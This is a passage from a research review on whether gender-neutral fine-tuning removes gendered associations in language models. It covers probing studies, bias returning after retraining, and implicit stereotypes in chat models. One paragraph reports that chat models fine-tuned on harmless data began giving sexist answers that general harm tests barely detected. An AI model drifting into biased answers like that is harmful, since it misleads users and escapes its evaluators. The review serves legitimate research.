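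The other models showed the same split between benchmark results and internal representations. Eleven of the twelve debiased versions improved on at least two of the three benchmarks, but Zakizadeh and Pilehvar consider only counterfactual pretraining clearly effective at reducing gender in the representations. Additional training with more dropout improved BERT-base on all three benchmarks, yet its compression rose from 23.47 to 24.63.

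Even in the best result, gender information was far from removed, and a probe could still identify nearly every time whether a biography was about a man or a woman. The average code length per label, which is one bit divided by the compression, was 0.043 bits for the original BERT-large and 0.083 bits after counterfactual pretraining. This means the probe gave the correct gender an average probability (a geometric mean) of 97% before and 94% after.

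The difference between early and late debiasing may also be smaller than it looks. A newly pretrained model differs from the original BERT-large in more than the gendered words in its training text. Increasing dropout during pretraining also lowered compression, though less than counterfactual data did. Since dropout doesn't target gender, part of the reduction in compression could come from pretraining the model again under different conditions. A BERT-large pretrained in the same way on unaltered text would have settled this.

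Zakizadeh and Pilehvar's results are best treated as indirect evidence about neutral rewriting, because their counterfactual augmentation probably swapped gendered words instead of neutralizing them. They write that the method "replaces gendered terms with neutral counterparts", but this is probably a slip, since the work they cite for it swaps male and female words. Their BERT-large models may also come from Webster, Wang and colleagues (2020), who pretrained versions of BERT-large with counterfactual data and with extra dropout in *Measuring and Reducing Gendered Correlations in Pre-trained Models*. *The MultiBERTs* (2021), which reuses that counterfactual data, describes it as sentences with randomly swapped gendered pronouns.

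### Ordinary fine-tuning also changes the score

Training unrelated to debiasing can lower compression just as sharply. When Zakizadeh and Pilehvar fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa to predict occupations from the unaltered biographies, compression fell substantially in all three models, most in the final layers. In many cases it ended up lower than in randomly initialized networks given the same fine-tuning.

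Orgad and colleagues had found the same in a larger test of one model, RoBERTa, whose fine-tuning they repeated ten times from different random starting points. Compression averaged 10.12 before fine-tuning and 4.12 after it. An untrained RoBERTa scored 5.61. An untrained network can score well above 1 because the biographies presumably contain words like "she", and even random calculations preserve traces of their input.

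Compression could therefore drop after gender-neutral fine-tuning because the model adapted its representations to the new text, not because the wording was neutral. As with Bartl and Leavy's benchmark results, telling these explanations apart would require comparing the model with a second copy fine-tuned on the original wording.

Orgad and colleagues did make such a comparison for other changes to the training text. The last column below gives the correlation, across occupations, between the share of women in an occupation and the difference in how often the model recognised the women and men in it. A value of 0 would mean that the model's errors did not follow the occupations' gender balance.

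| Biographies used for fine-tuning | Compression | Correlation of errors with gender balance |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 4.12 | 0.76 |
| Balanced by repeating examples | 8.52 | 0.73 |
| Balanced by removing examples | 3.57 | 0.32 |
| Names and gendered words deleted | 1.70 | 0.70 |

Removing examples more than halved the bias in the predictions without significantly changing compression. Deleting gendered words made gender much harder to read from the model's representations, but the errors followed the gender balance almost as closely as before. Of these methods, deletion is the most similar to neutral rewriting, because both remove "he" and "she" from the training text. A model fine-tuned on neutral text may similarly stop encoding whether a person is a man or a woman, but still treat nurses and surgeons differently because of other clues. This is only an analogy, since these models were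 trained to classify biographies rather than to generate text.

### Readable gender and readable stereotypes

Most probes on biographies test whether a model encodes a person's actual gender, which even a model without stereotypes would need to do. Much of BERT-large's score of 23.08 may reflect this ability rather than stereotyping. A lower score is also not always an improvement, because the GPT-2 model that wrote "they" even after "the sportswoman" might well score lower than one that encoded the word's meaning.

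Orgad and colleagues ran a second, more relevant experiment that probed for the stereotype itself. They hid the pronouns in sentences such as the one about the physician and the secretary, and trained a probe to predict from the profession word alone whether men or women dominate that profession in US labour statistics. They tested the probe on professions it had not seen in training, so it could not succeed by memorising a list.

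In coreference resolution, the task of working out whom a pronoun refers to, fine-tuning had the opposite effect. Pretrained RoBERTa scored 0.96, meaning the probe did slightly worse than guessing, and the fine-tuned model scored 1.98. Fine-tuning with counterfactual augmentation lowered the score to 1.50 and reduced the performance gap between stereotypical and counter-stereotypical sentences from 6.63 points to 2.30. The stereotype was harder to detect than after ordinary fine-tuning and had less influence on the answers, although the probe could still find some of it.

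In *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, Hai and Li (2026) looked for stereotypes in sentences similar to those that neutral rewriting produces. They first trained a probe to tell sentences about men from matching sentences about women. Every profession appeared equally often with men and women, so the probe could not learn that some professions are mostly male. They then applied it to 160 sentences that each mentioned one of 16 professions and referred to the worker only with neutral words such as "person".

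Their score, the AUC, is the chance that the probe rates a random sentence about a male-dominated profession as more male than a random sentence about a female-dominated one. Guessing gives 0.5. Four sizes of GPT-2, BERT-base and the chat model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored between 0.688 and 0.873, with Qwen the highest. So to some extent, these models represent a "person" in a male-dominated profession as they would represent a man. Hai and Li did not fine-tune any of them on neutral text, so the result shows only that a model that has already learned the stereotype still represents it when a sentence uses neutral words.

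The lower scores are less certain than Hai and Li report, because their significance test treats the 160 sentences as independent when ten sentences about the same profession are nearly one observation. Counting each profession once, with nine male-dominated and seven female-dominated, their formula gives a standard deviation of about 0.15 for chance results. A score of 0.688 could then easily be due to chance, but a score of 0.873 would be unlikely to be.

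Hai and Li also trained a probe directly on the neutral sentences, and it scored a perfect 1.000 for every model. They conclude that the representations fully encode the occupational stereotype. But they appear to have split the training and test sentences by the combination of profession and sentence pattern, so the same profession could occur in both sets. The probe could then have learned the 16 professions individually, and might have scored just as well if they had been divided into two groups arbitrarily.

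The study also gives a reason to distrust probes that find nothing, because a test on mostly neutral text can make gender look nearly absent from a model that encodes it very clearly. Probes scored 1.000 for all six models when every sentence named a gender, but the gender scores for the same models fell to between 0.67 and 0.72 when only 30% of sentences did. The neutral sentences explain most of the fall. A probe that recognises every gendered sentence ranks a pair correctly whenever at least one of the two is gendered, which happens in 1 − 0.7² = 51% of pairs. It has to guess on the other 49% and gets half of them right, so its best possible score is about 0.755.

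### Whether a model uses what a probe can read

A probe is a separate program, and it may pick up information that the model ignores. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, tested whether associations in word vectors predict bias in the systems that use them. They measured, for example, how much closer male words were to career words than to family words. Then they trained coreference or hate speech detection systems that used the vectors and compared each system's performance for different groups. They repeatedly weakened or strengthened the associations, in English and Spanish, and obtained results for hundreds of systems.

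No correlation held across tasks, languages and types of vector. The clearest positive correlation was in English coreference, and it appeared for only one of the two types of vector. In English hate-speech detection, when the researchers altered the finished vectors, weaker associations went with a smaller gap between groups in how much hate speech the system caught. When they altered the training text instead, which is closer to what neutral rewriting does, weaker associations went with a larger gap.

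Part of the problem was that the two measurements used different words. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) repeated the analysis with the same words in both and found moderate to high correlations for coreference, but still little or none for hate speech. Even when the vectors had an association score of 0, there was still a gap of about 0.1 in coreference performance, on a scale from 0 to 1.

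Compression has a similar weakness. It correlated well with biased predictions in some of Orgad and colleagues' tests, where both were measured on the same dataset. When *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) measured them on different datasets, compression explained only 2.5% of the variation in bias. A probe of profession words in short test sentences may therefore reveal very little about how the same model handles real biographies, let alone letters of reference.

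Representations can still matter. Changing a representation and observing the output is a more direct test of whether a model uses the information in it than looking for correlations. *The Birth of Bias* (2022) did this with a small language model of an older type. Changing the gender bias in the model's input vectors also changed the bias in a later task, so the model was using that information, at least in this case.

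The effect of changing a model's representations may vary by task. Webster and colleagues compared the original BERT-large with their version pretrained on counterfactual data, after fine-tuning both for three tasks. When the models judged how similar sentences about "a man" or "a woman" were to sentences about a profession, the correlation between their preferences and the real share of women in the profession fell from 0.56 to 0.06. In coreference, the corresponding correlation fell from 0.37 to 0.25. In predicting occupations from biographies, the link between the models' errors and each occupation's gender balance did not weaken, with a slope of 0.29 for the original model and 0.32 for the counterfactual version. If this is the model that Zakizadeh and Pilehvar probed, the pretraining nearly halved the compression of gender in these biographies without making the model's predictions about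 them fairer.

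## Does the association come back when the model is trained again?

Some of the association comes back. When researchers debiased a model by balancing its training data and then retrained only its last layer on the original data, most of the old pattern of errors returned. When they instead deleted names and gendered words, which is closer to gender-neutral rewriting, almost none of the pattern returned, but the deletion had reduced the bias only slightly. These models classified biographies or identified whom a pronoun referred to. No known study has retrained a text-generating model after fine-tuning it on a gender-neutral corpus, so all the evidence is indirect.

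### How the recovery test works

A classifier built on a language model has two parts. The language model turns a biography into a list of numbers, called a representation. For each occupation, the last layer multiplies each of these numbers by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. Bias in the predictions can come from either part, so we can't tell from fairer predictions alone which part has changed.

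The last layer alone can make a large difference. In the experiment described earlier, when Orgad and colleagues trained only that layer, balancing the biographies lowered the correlation between the errors and the occupations' gender balance from 0.84 to 0.16.

Their recovery test works in the other direction:

1. Fine-tune the whole classifier on debiased data and measure its bias.
2. Freeze the language model, so that its parameters can no longer change.
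3. Train a new last layer on the original, biased data.
4. Measure the bias again, and compare it with that of a classifier that went through the same steps without any debiasing.

The new layer can only use information already in the representations. If debiasing removed the information the classifier needs to treat women and men differently, less bias should return, even though the new training data are biased.

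### What returned in occupation prediction

The correlation between the errors and the occupations' gender balance can be high even when the errors are small. The table therefore adds the average gap, which is the difference between the shares of women and men whose occupation the classifier recognises, ignoring which gender does better. (Orgad and colleagues publish the sum of the gaps, which the table divides by the 28 occupations.)

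| Biographies used for fine-tuning | Correlation before retraining | Correlation after | Average gap before retraining | Average gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.76 | 0.78 | 8.5 points | 8.9 points |
| Balanced by repeating examples | 0.73 | 0.81 | 7.7 points | 9.3 points |
| Balanced by removing examples | 0.32 | 0.70 | 5.7 points | 7.7 points |
| Names and gendered words deleted | 0.70 | 0.71 | 7.2 points | 7.1 points |

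Removing examples gave the best results before retraining, lowering the correlation by 0.44. After retraining, the correlation was only 0.07 lower than in the classifier without debiasing. Orgad and colleagues call this debiasing primarily cosmetic. That is a fair description of the pattern of errors, but less so of their size, since about 40% of the reduction in the average gap remained after retraining.

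Repeating examples left the classifier more biased by both measures than the one without debiasing, but this showed only after retraining. Orgad and colleagues suggest that repeatedly seeing the same few biographies of the rarer gender encourages a model to link gender with occupation. Compression, the score of how easily a probe can read gender from the representations, had already doubled, which was an early sign of the problem.

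Compression predicted bias after retraining better than bias before it. Across all the runs, it explained 5% of the variation in the size of the gaps before retraining and 45% afterwards. The relationship was weaker in a second model, DeBERTa, where the figures were 0% and 20%.

Deleting names and gendered words produced the most stable result. After retraining, the average gap was about the same as before and the smallest of the four, a fifth below that of the classifier without debiasing. But deletion had barely changed the pattern of errors before retraining, so the stable gap is little evidence that the debiasing worked.

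### Why deleting gendered words changed so little

Deletion did reduce how often a probe could identify gender in the representations, from 90.7% to 68.8% of the time. The gaps remained because a classifier can treat women and men differently without representing anyone's gender.

Suppose that 80% of male surgeons' biographies mention trauma surgery, but only 50% of female surgeons' biographies do. Suppose also that a classifier recognises 90% of the surgeons whose biographies mention it and 60% of the others. It will then recognise 84% of the men and 75% of the women, a gap of 9 points. Deleting "he" and "she" would change neither figure. Yet the same clue is a poor guide to gender: with equal numbers of men and women, someone who guessed "man" whenever a biography mentioned trauma surgery would be right only 65% of the time. (All these figures are invented.)

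Orgad and colleagues looked for such clues in the real biographies. They trained a simple classifier to guess gender from the text left after deletion, removed the ten most revealing words for each gender, and repeated this. "Children" and "families" indicated women, and "software" and "sports" indicated men. Some of these words reflect the different occupations of women and men, but words also indicated gender within a single occupation. Among nurses, "midwife" and "faculty" indicated women, and "emergency" and "forces" indicated men.

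Balancing the training data by removing examples leaves "she" in the text but makes it useless for predicting an occupation, because every occupation now has as many women as men. The classifier learns to ignore gender, but the language model still represents it, so a new last layer trained on the original biographies can use gender again.

Gender-neutral rewriting, like deletion, leaves other clues to gender in the text. A model fine-tuned on such text might show little return of bias after retraining because the associations those clues carry never weakened.

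### Partial recovery in pronoun resolution

More of the effect of counterfactual augmentation remained after the model was trained again. Orgad and colleagues tested it in coreference resolution, measuring the gap in performance between sentences that fit occupational stereotypes and sentences that defy them.

| Training text | Gap before retraining | Gap after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 6.63 | 6.07 |
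| Names removed | 7.26 | 7.42 |
| Counterfactual augmentation | 2.30 | 3.67 |
| Names removed and counterfactual augmentation | 2.42 | 2.86 |

When the model debiased with augmentation was trained again, some of the bias returned, but the gap stayed well below the 6.07 of the model without debiasing. Relative to that model, the augmented model kept 55% of its original improvement, or 76% when the researchers also removed names. Names may carry some of the association that gender-swapping leaves behind, although removing them without augmentation did not help. The two augmented models had almost the same compression scores (1.50 and 1.54), so compression did not predict which would keep more of its improvement.

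The result is more encouraging for augmentation than for neutral text, which lacks the direct evidence that both women and men do a job.

All these experiments treated gender as either male or female, as Orgad and colleagues acknowledge. The experiments used versions of RoBERTa with about 120 million parameters, and the systems chose from fixed options instead of writing text. A text-generating model has no separate last layer for a single task, so researchers cannot apply the test to it in exactly the same way.

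### Does bias return, or does the model learn it again?

Retraining on biased data could teach a model bias that it didn't have before. In *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) trained a RoBERTa with random starting parameters instead of pretrained ones to predict occupations from biographies without pronouns. Its gaps across occupations closely matched those of a pretrained RoBERTa, with a correlation of 0.93, so the biographies alone were enough to teach almost the same pattern.

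Orgad and colleagues limited this problem by freezing the language model, so its representations could not change. But the new last layer could still learn from biased biographies which words go with which occupation. A returning gap therefore shows that the representations can support biased predictions, but the language model may not have linked surgeons to men before the retraining.

Steed and colleagues also tried reducing bias before fine-tuning, by removing gender from the pretrained model's word vectors. This weakened the model's preference for "he" or "she" in sentences about occupations, but the classifier's gender gaps barely changed, even when the researchers applied the correction at 50 times its normal strength. The classifier was still 1.3 times as likely to recognise a surgeon whose biography had originally used "he" as one whose biography had originally used "she".

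The fine-tuning data explained much more than the pretrained model's bias did. When the share of women's biographies in an occupation was 10% higher, the classifier's success rate for women relative to men was 6.5% higher. When the pretrained model's bias was lower by as much as the correction lowered it for nurses, that relative rate differed by only 0.5%.

Balancing the biographies made little difference in Steed and colleagues' experiment, but it sharply reduced the gaps in Orgad and colleagues' experiment before retraining. This is probably because Steed and colleagues had already deleted the pronouns. Their classifier relied mostly on other words, and those words can still differ between women's and men's biographies when there are equal numbers of each. If so, balancing mainly prevents a classifier from using explicit statements of gender.

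In another of their experiments, pretraining had a more lasting effect. They trained RoBERTa to detect toxic comments, and it tended to flag harmless text that mentioned certain groups of people. They then removed every comment containing any of 50 words for such groups, including "gay" and "Muslim", from the training data. The pretrained model still wrongly flagged harmless text in much the same pattern as before (a correlation of 0.93), but the pattern disappeared in a model without pretraining (0.09).

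This is a helpful analogy for neutral text because it tests what happens when fine-tuning only omits certain words. The model kept treating those words as it had learned to in pretraining. A model fine-tuned on text without "he" and "she" could likewise keep what it had learned about when to use them. The analogy is imperfect, since a neutral corpus also trains the model to use "they" instead.

### When the whole model trains again

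Developers often fine-tune a model more than once, so a debiased model may later learn a new task from ordinary data. In *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Jin, Barbieri and colleagues (2020) tested whether the effects of debiasing last through this later training. They trained a separate classifier to predict gender from RoBERTa's representations while fine-tuning RoBERTa to make that classifier fail. They then discarded the last layer and fine-tuned the whole model again, this time without debiasing.

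For gender, little of the benefit survived the second round of training. The first row below is for occupation prediction, where the model trained on one half of the biographies and then the other. The second row is for a model that trained on biographies and then on coreference resolution. Lower figures mean less bias, but the rows use different scales.

| Task in the final round | One round, no debiasing | Two rounds, no debiasing | Two rounds, debiasing in the first |
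|---|---|---|---|
| Occupation prediction | 13.83 | 12.59 | 11.99 |
| Coreference resolution | 8.04 | 10.54 | 9.27 |

In occupation prediction, debiasing in the first round lowered the final gap by only 0.60, which is close to the variation between repeated runs. Debiasing the model directly in a single round was far more effective, reducing the gap from 13.83 to 9.61. (One table in the paper appears to label these gaps as coreference scores, but another gives the same measure its proper name.)

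In coreference resolution, the model was more biased if it had first been trained on biographies, and debiasing undid only about half of the increase. A setup that tackled several kinds of bias at once reached 4.93 in the only one of six runs that produced a usable model.

Jin and colleagues conclude that the effects of debiasing carry over to new tasks, though their results support this better for hate speech than for gender. For example, debiasing on one hate speech dataset reduced false accusations against particular groups after the model was trained on another. Their method acts directly on the representations, so their results are weak evidence of how long the effects of gender-neutral text would last.

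### What happens in text-generating models

Recent studies of text-generating models suggest that stereotypes form early and that ordinary later training leaves them largely in place. In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) examined more than 780 model versions saved at different points in training. In the 1-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2, stereotyping rose most sharply in the first 7% of pretraining, as the model acquired basic language ability. The overall level of stereotyping then stayed fairly stable, including during the training that turned the base model into a chat model.

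The researchers also compared how base and chat models represent stereotypes. They added random noise to a model's input for a word such as "girl" in a sentence, which weakened the model's preference for the stereotypical continuation. They then restored the original internal numbers at one point in the network and measured how much of the preference returned. About as much returned when they used numbers from the chat model in the base model, or the reverse. In these respects, chat training had left the internal basis of gender stereotypes almost unchanged in small versions of OLMo 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2.

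Yahia and colleagues conclude that effective debiasing has to happen during pretraining. Their evidence doesn't establish this, because the fine-tuning they studied was general chat training that didn't specifically target gendered associations. Their results show that these associations can easily survive fine-tuning, but a more targeted method might still weaken them.

Prompting also leaves gendered associations largely in place, which is less surprising because it changes none of a model's parameters. *Bias after Prompting* (2025), from researchers at Apple, reports a correlation of at least 0.94 between gender bias in coreference resolution before and after prompting. The paper contrasts this with earlier findings that pretrained bias does not transfer to fine-tuned models. The two results are compatible because fine-tuning gives a model new data that can outweigh what it learned before,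 while a prompt leaves it relying mainly on pretraining.

Fine-tuning on harmless text can also make a chat model more sexist. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) trained four chat models on about 1,000 questions and answers in which choosing by sex was appropriate, such as selecting animals for breeding, then asked them about the treatment of women and men, for instance at work. Another AI model judged 0.6% to 3.4% of answers clearly unacceptable before this training and 29.2% to 51.1% after it.

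The models probably applied a newly learned pattern to the wrong questions rather than recovering an old association. Questions about animals and people had similar representations, and fine-tuning shifted both in similar ways. But a user would still see a model that had seemed fair begin to give sexist answers. General tests of harmful behaviour barely detected the change, so developers who retrain a debiased model need to test it for gender bias again.

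The effect of ordinary fine-tuning on fairness can also depend on the technique. In *Efficiency vs. Alignment*, Taraghi, Pequignot and colleagues (2025) tested 235 variants of four chat models after training on harmless conversations. Methods that add small trainable modules, called adapters, generally disturbed fairness less than methods that train an artificial prompt. Both kinds leave the original parameters unchanged, so if a developer used an adapter for gender-neutral fine-tuning, anyone with access to the model could switch it off and get the original associations back without retraining.

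A recovery test for text-generating models should not teach the association it is meant to detect. Researchers could fine-tune a model on neutral text, then retrain it on sentences that use "he" and "she" equally often but mention no occupations. After "The manager said that", the invented model from earlier gave "he" a probability of 0.08, "she" 0.02 and "they" 0.90. If retraining only reversed the general rise of "they", "he" would return to 0.72 and "she" to 0.18. A model that had lost the association, with 0.05 for each gendered pronoun, would end up at 0.45 for each. This test would also need a second copy fine-tuned on the original gendered wording for comparison.

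## Do chat models that answer neutrally still show gendered associations?

Many chat models that answer neutrally still show gendered associations. GPT-4 overwhelmingly rejected the claim that women are bad at managing people, but when assigning two workshops to Julia and Ben, it tended to give Ben the one on management. Still, neutrality sometimes extends beyond a model's stated opinions. Reinforcement learning, a late stage of chat training, has made ChatGPT's replies to men and women more alike in ordinary use.

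This evidence is indirect because developers don't rely on a neutral corpus to make chat models answer neutrally. After instruction tuning, they usually apply reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to give the kinds of answers that people or another program have rated highly. A model trained this way can learn to reject sexist statements while still associating managers with men. Gender-neutral fine-tuning uses only text, without ratings, but it could fail in the same way, by changing what the model writes and little else.

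### Sorting words between Ben and Julia

GPT-4 looks almost unbiased when researchers ask about stereotypes openly. It correctly replied that there was not enough information to 98% of the ambiguous questions in one benchmark, according to Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*. They therefore designed a less direct test, based on one in which psychologists measure how quickly people sort words into categories. Instead of timing a chat model, they had it match words with names. One of the prompts, slightly reworded, is:

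> Here is a list of words. For each one, choose Ben or Julia and write the name after it. The words are: salary, wedding, office, children, home, management, relatives, career, parents, business, marriage, corporation, family, professional.

The score depends on how many of each name's words fit the stereotype:

score = (family words given to Julia ÷ all words given to Julia) + (career words given to Ben ÷ all words given to Ben) − 1

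A model that follows the stereotype for every word scores 1, one that always reverses it scores −1, and random answers average about 0. In one test with school subjects, GPT-4 assigned five humanities subjects and two sciences to "girl", and five sciences and two humanities subjects to "boy". Its score was 5/7 + 5/7 − 1 = 0.43.

The researchers tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, Claude 3 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus, Alpaca 7B and three sizes of Llama 2 Chat. They found moderate associations between gender and careers, science and power. The models tended to match women's names or female roles with home, the humanities and words for a lack of power. All eight linked science more with boys than with girls. Larger models generally showed stronger associations across the 21 stereotypes in the study, which also covered race, religion and health.

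More recent models still show these associations. In *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, Apsel and Jones (2026) repeated the test with GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B. With step-by-step reasoning switched off, the four models averaged 0.83 for careers, 0.53 for science and 0.68 for power.

### Knowing a stereotype and acting on it

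A high score may only mean that the model inferred the intended sorting. The two names differ in gender, the words are about work and family, and the prompt gives no other basis for matching them. An unprejudiced person might sort them the same way. More capable models may be better at detecting the pattern, which could explain why larger ones scored higher.

Psychologists also debate what the original test measures. Apsel and Jones describe an increasingly common view that it measures which ideas people have often encountered together, not what they personally believe. Bai and colleagues don't want every model to score 0, because a model has to know a stereotype to recognise it in a text.

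Like a CrowS-Pairs score, the result is also a poor measure of how strong an association is, because a model that always writes the likelier name can score 1 even when its preferences are slight.

To test whether the associations affect decisions, Bai and colleagues gave the models a second task. For example, a model wrote short profiles of Julia and Ben, a young married couple about to run two workshops, one on weddings and one on management. It then had to suggest who should lead each one. An unbiased model would choose the stereotypical arrangement half the time.

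On average, the models chose the stereotypical option significantly more often. In the gender tests, the effect was strongest for workplace decisions, where the models more often chose men to lead the career workshops. The bias was smaller in the decision tests than in the word tests, and the models refused to answer about 20% of the decision tests but none of the word tests.

GPT-4's answers on the two tasks were also related. Across all the stereotypes, a 1-point rise in the association score multiplied the odds of a discriminatory decision by 2.68, which would turn a 50% chance into about 73%. But the researchers put both tasks in one prompt, so GPT-4 may partly have been staying consistent with its earlier answers.

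The workshop question still forces a choice between a man and a woman. When Bai and colleagues instead asked GPT-4 yes-or-no questions about one person at a time, it agreed 91% of the time that a female student should study science. Across all the stereotypes, it approved favourable roles about equally often for members of disadvantaged groups (97%) and others (93%), but approved unfavourable roles much more often for the disadvantaged groups (85% compared with 59%). These averages are not specific to gender, but they show that bias can appear without a forced comparison. In the recruiter experiment described earlier, the models also rated one candidate at a time and still scored women lower for jobs with agentic wording.

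Other studies have found less effect on decisions. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024) cites one by Morehouse and others in which GPT-4 had biased associations that did not strongly affect tasks such as evaluating cover letters. Associations may matter most when a model has little other relevant information. A cover letter contains a lot, whereas the profiles of Julia and Ben give a model little reason to prefer either for management.

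### Rejecting a sentence the model has just written

A chat model may label as wrong a stereotype that it has just produced. In *A Comparative Study of Explicit and Implicit Gender Biases*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2024) asked models to fill in X and Y in sentences such as "X are nurses as Y are surgeons". GPT-3.5 wrote "Women are nurses as men are surgeons". When asked whether that sentence was right or wrong, it answered "Wrong" and explained that gender does not limit anyone's choice of profession.

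The researchers used ten pairs of occupations and ran each stage 2,000 times per model. GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 1, Claude 2 and Llama 2 70B produced far more stereotypes when filling in the sentences than they endorsed when judging them. The gap was statistically significant for nine pairs in GPT-3.5 and for all ten in the other models. More capable models tended to produce more stereotypes and endorse fewer.

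The two answers do not necessarily contradict each other. "Women are nurses as men are surgeons" is a sweeping generalisation, and someone who knows that most nurses are women can still correctly call it wrong. The unfinished sentence also invites a contrast between two groups, and men and women are an obvious choice. The experiment does show that whether a model calls a stereotype wrong does not reliably predict whether it will write one.

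A second experiment is more convincing because it constrained the model's answers less. Zhao and colleagues had GPT-4 write 200 stories from prompts like "Write a story about surgeon and nurse" and another 200 from prompts that also included the word "gender". Stories that gave both occupations their stereotypical gender were far more common than stories that reversed them when the prompt left out the word, but less common when it was included. GPT-4 could write about male nurses and female surgeons, but it did so mainly when the prompt mentioned gender.

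The Llama 2 model, which Zhao and colleagues describe as having had no training in human values, also showed the gap, though less strongly. They conclude that such training cannot be the only cause. Pretraining text contains both stereotypes and criticism of them, so a model could learn to produce each in its usual context.

### A possible explanation from research on race

Chat training may teach a model to avoid bias only where it detects a sensitive subject. The best evidence is from *Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025), which studied racial stereotypes in Llama 3. It compared the 70B base model with its chat version on two kinds of prompt. In the first, the model had to say how much it agreed with a statement linking "black" to something negative, such as a weapon. In the second, it had to match "black" and "white" with positive and negative words.

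| | Base model | Chat model | Unbiased result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees with the biased statement | 49.6% | 8.1% | about 0% |
| Matches "black" with the negative words | 64.1% | 91.4% | about 50% |

Chat training sharply reduced open bias but increased indirect bias. In the smaller 8B models, the chat version mostly represented "black" and "white" in the matching task as colours, while the base model represented the colour and race meanings about equally. Sun, Mao and colleagues suggest that the prompt didn't trigger the chat model's safeguards because the model hadn't represented it as possibly being about race.

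The researchers tested this by making the 8B chat model represent race more strongly. Inserting activations taken from a prompt that was plainly about race lowered the share of biased matches from 97.3% to 71.2%. Fine-tuning on 431 examples in which the two words referred to people lowered it to 42.4%.

No one has shown that the same mechanism operates for gender, and Sun, Mao and colleagues leave that question to future research. The mechanism fits GPT-4's stories, where mentioning gender reversed the usual pattern. It fits the word test less well, because GPT-4 still followed the stereotype when given "Ben" and "Julia", names that clearly indicate gender. In the race study, by contrast, names such as "DeShawn" and "Jake" reduced the chat model's biased matches to 38.5%.

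If the mechanism does apply to gender, neutral fine-tuning could make a model worse at detecting when a stereotype is influencing its answer. The risk would apply to models that have learned to ignore gender, like the GPT-2 that preferred "they" even after "the sportswoman". This is speculation, but developers could test for the effect by running the word test before and after fine-tuning.

### What step-by-step reasoning changes

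Many recent chat models can write out intermediate reasoning steps before answering. Apsel and Jones tested whether this weakens the associations. They ran each version of the word test 50 times per model. The GPT columns compare two different models, GPT-4.1 without reasoning and o3 with it.

| | GPT, off | GPT, on | Claude Opus 4.1, off | Claude Opus 4.1, on | Gemini 2.5 Flash, off | Gemini 2.5 Flash, on |
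|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Career | 0.989 | 0.225 | 0.995 | 0.028 | 0.813 | 0.691 |
| Science | 0.641 | 0.280 | 0.596 | 0.099 | 0.569 | 0.643 |
| Power | 0.576 | 0.027 | 0.703 | −0.247 | 0.688 | 0.676 |

Claude's association between men and careers almost disappeared, and its answers about power leaned against the stereotype. The scores of Gemini and Llama 3.3 did not change significantly. The Llama comparison is of little use, however, because Llama was instructed both to think step by step and to include no additional text in its response, so it had no room to write out any reasoning.

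The Claude result clearly shows suppression without removal. Switching reasoning on does not change a model's parameters, so the same parameters produced a score of 0.995 in one setting and 0.028 in the other. Whatever produced the stereotypical answers was still in the model. But someone who always uses Claude with reasoning would get fewer stereotypical answers on such a task.

Apsel and Jones also tested words that have no connection with social groups. For example, "cause" is neutral but often appears with unpleasant things, while "restore" often appears with pleasant ones. Reasoning didn't reduce the models' tendency to match words like "cause" with unpleasant things and words like "restore" with pleasant ones. This suggests that reasoning helps a model apply what it has learned about stereotypes, rather than weakening word associations in general.

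Step-by-step prompting helps smaller open models less reliably. *Mechanics of Bias and Reasoning* (Pearman, Osborne and colleagues, 2026) tested five models with 7 to 32 billion parameters on four benchmarks of gender bias. Every question offered a stereotypical answer, an answer against the stereotype and a version of "cannot be determined", which was always correct. On one benchmark, step-by-step prompting raised the share of correct answers from 43% to 76% for Llama 3 8B and from 64% to 95% for Mistral 7B. On another, it lowered the share from 85% to 68% for QwQ, a model trained specifically for reasoning.

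Pearman and colleagues suspect that some of the gains come from the models having seen the benchmarks in training. The models' reasoning contained openly biased statements only on the newest of the four benchmarks, which was released after their training data had been collected. When given questions from the best-known benchmark, some models reproduced text from it that was not in the prompt.

The researchers also trained probes on the models' representations during reasoning, and most could predict which of the three answers the model would choose. They conclude that gender bias remains embedded in the model. This goes further than the evidence, because the probes may be detecting only the decision itself. They would succeed even if the model had no gendered associations and chose for some other reason.

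### Neutral descriptions and male guesses

Researchers can compare neutral wording with internal representations more directly in models that read images. Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input*, showed four small open models pictures of workers whose faces were hidden or missing. They used 60 artificial images for each of 15 occupations, and a person checked that none had visible signs of gender.

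When the researchers asked what the person was doing, three of the four models almost always used neutral wording, such as "the person". The fourth, LLaVA, sometimes mentioned a gender, usually male. The researchers then asked each model to guess whether the person was male or female. The table shows the percentage of "male" guesses for eight of the occupations.

| Occupation | Women in the US workforce | Qwen2-VL | Qwen2.5-VL | LLaVA | InternVL2.5 |
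|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firefighter | 5% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Florist | 66% | 85% | 83% | 88% | 82% |
| Librarian | 85% | 63% | 52% | 78% | 77% |
| Nurse | 87% | 33% | 35% | 58% | 47% |
| Hairdresser | 92% | 88% | 88% | 97% | 92% |
| Babysitter | 93% | 72% | 72% | 97% | 83% |
| Preschool teacher | 97% | 40% | 47% | 73% | 53% |
| Makeup artist | 98% | 12% | 20% | 40% | 12% |

These guesses combine two associations. The models guessed "female" more often for nurses than for firefighters, which fits the occupational stereotype. They also tended to treat an unidentified person as a man, even in occupations where nearly all workers are women. The neutrally fine-tuned GPT-2 showed a similar general tendency toward men when it continued sentences about "athletes" with "men".

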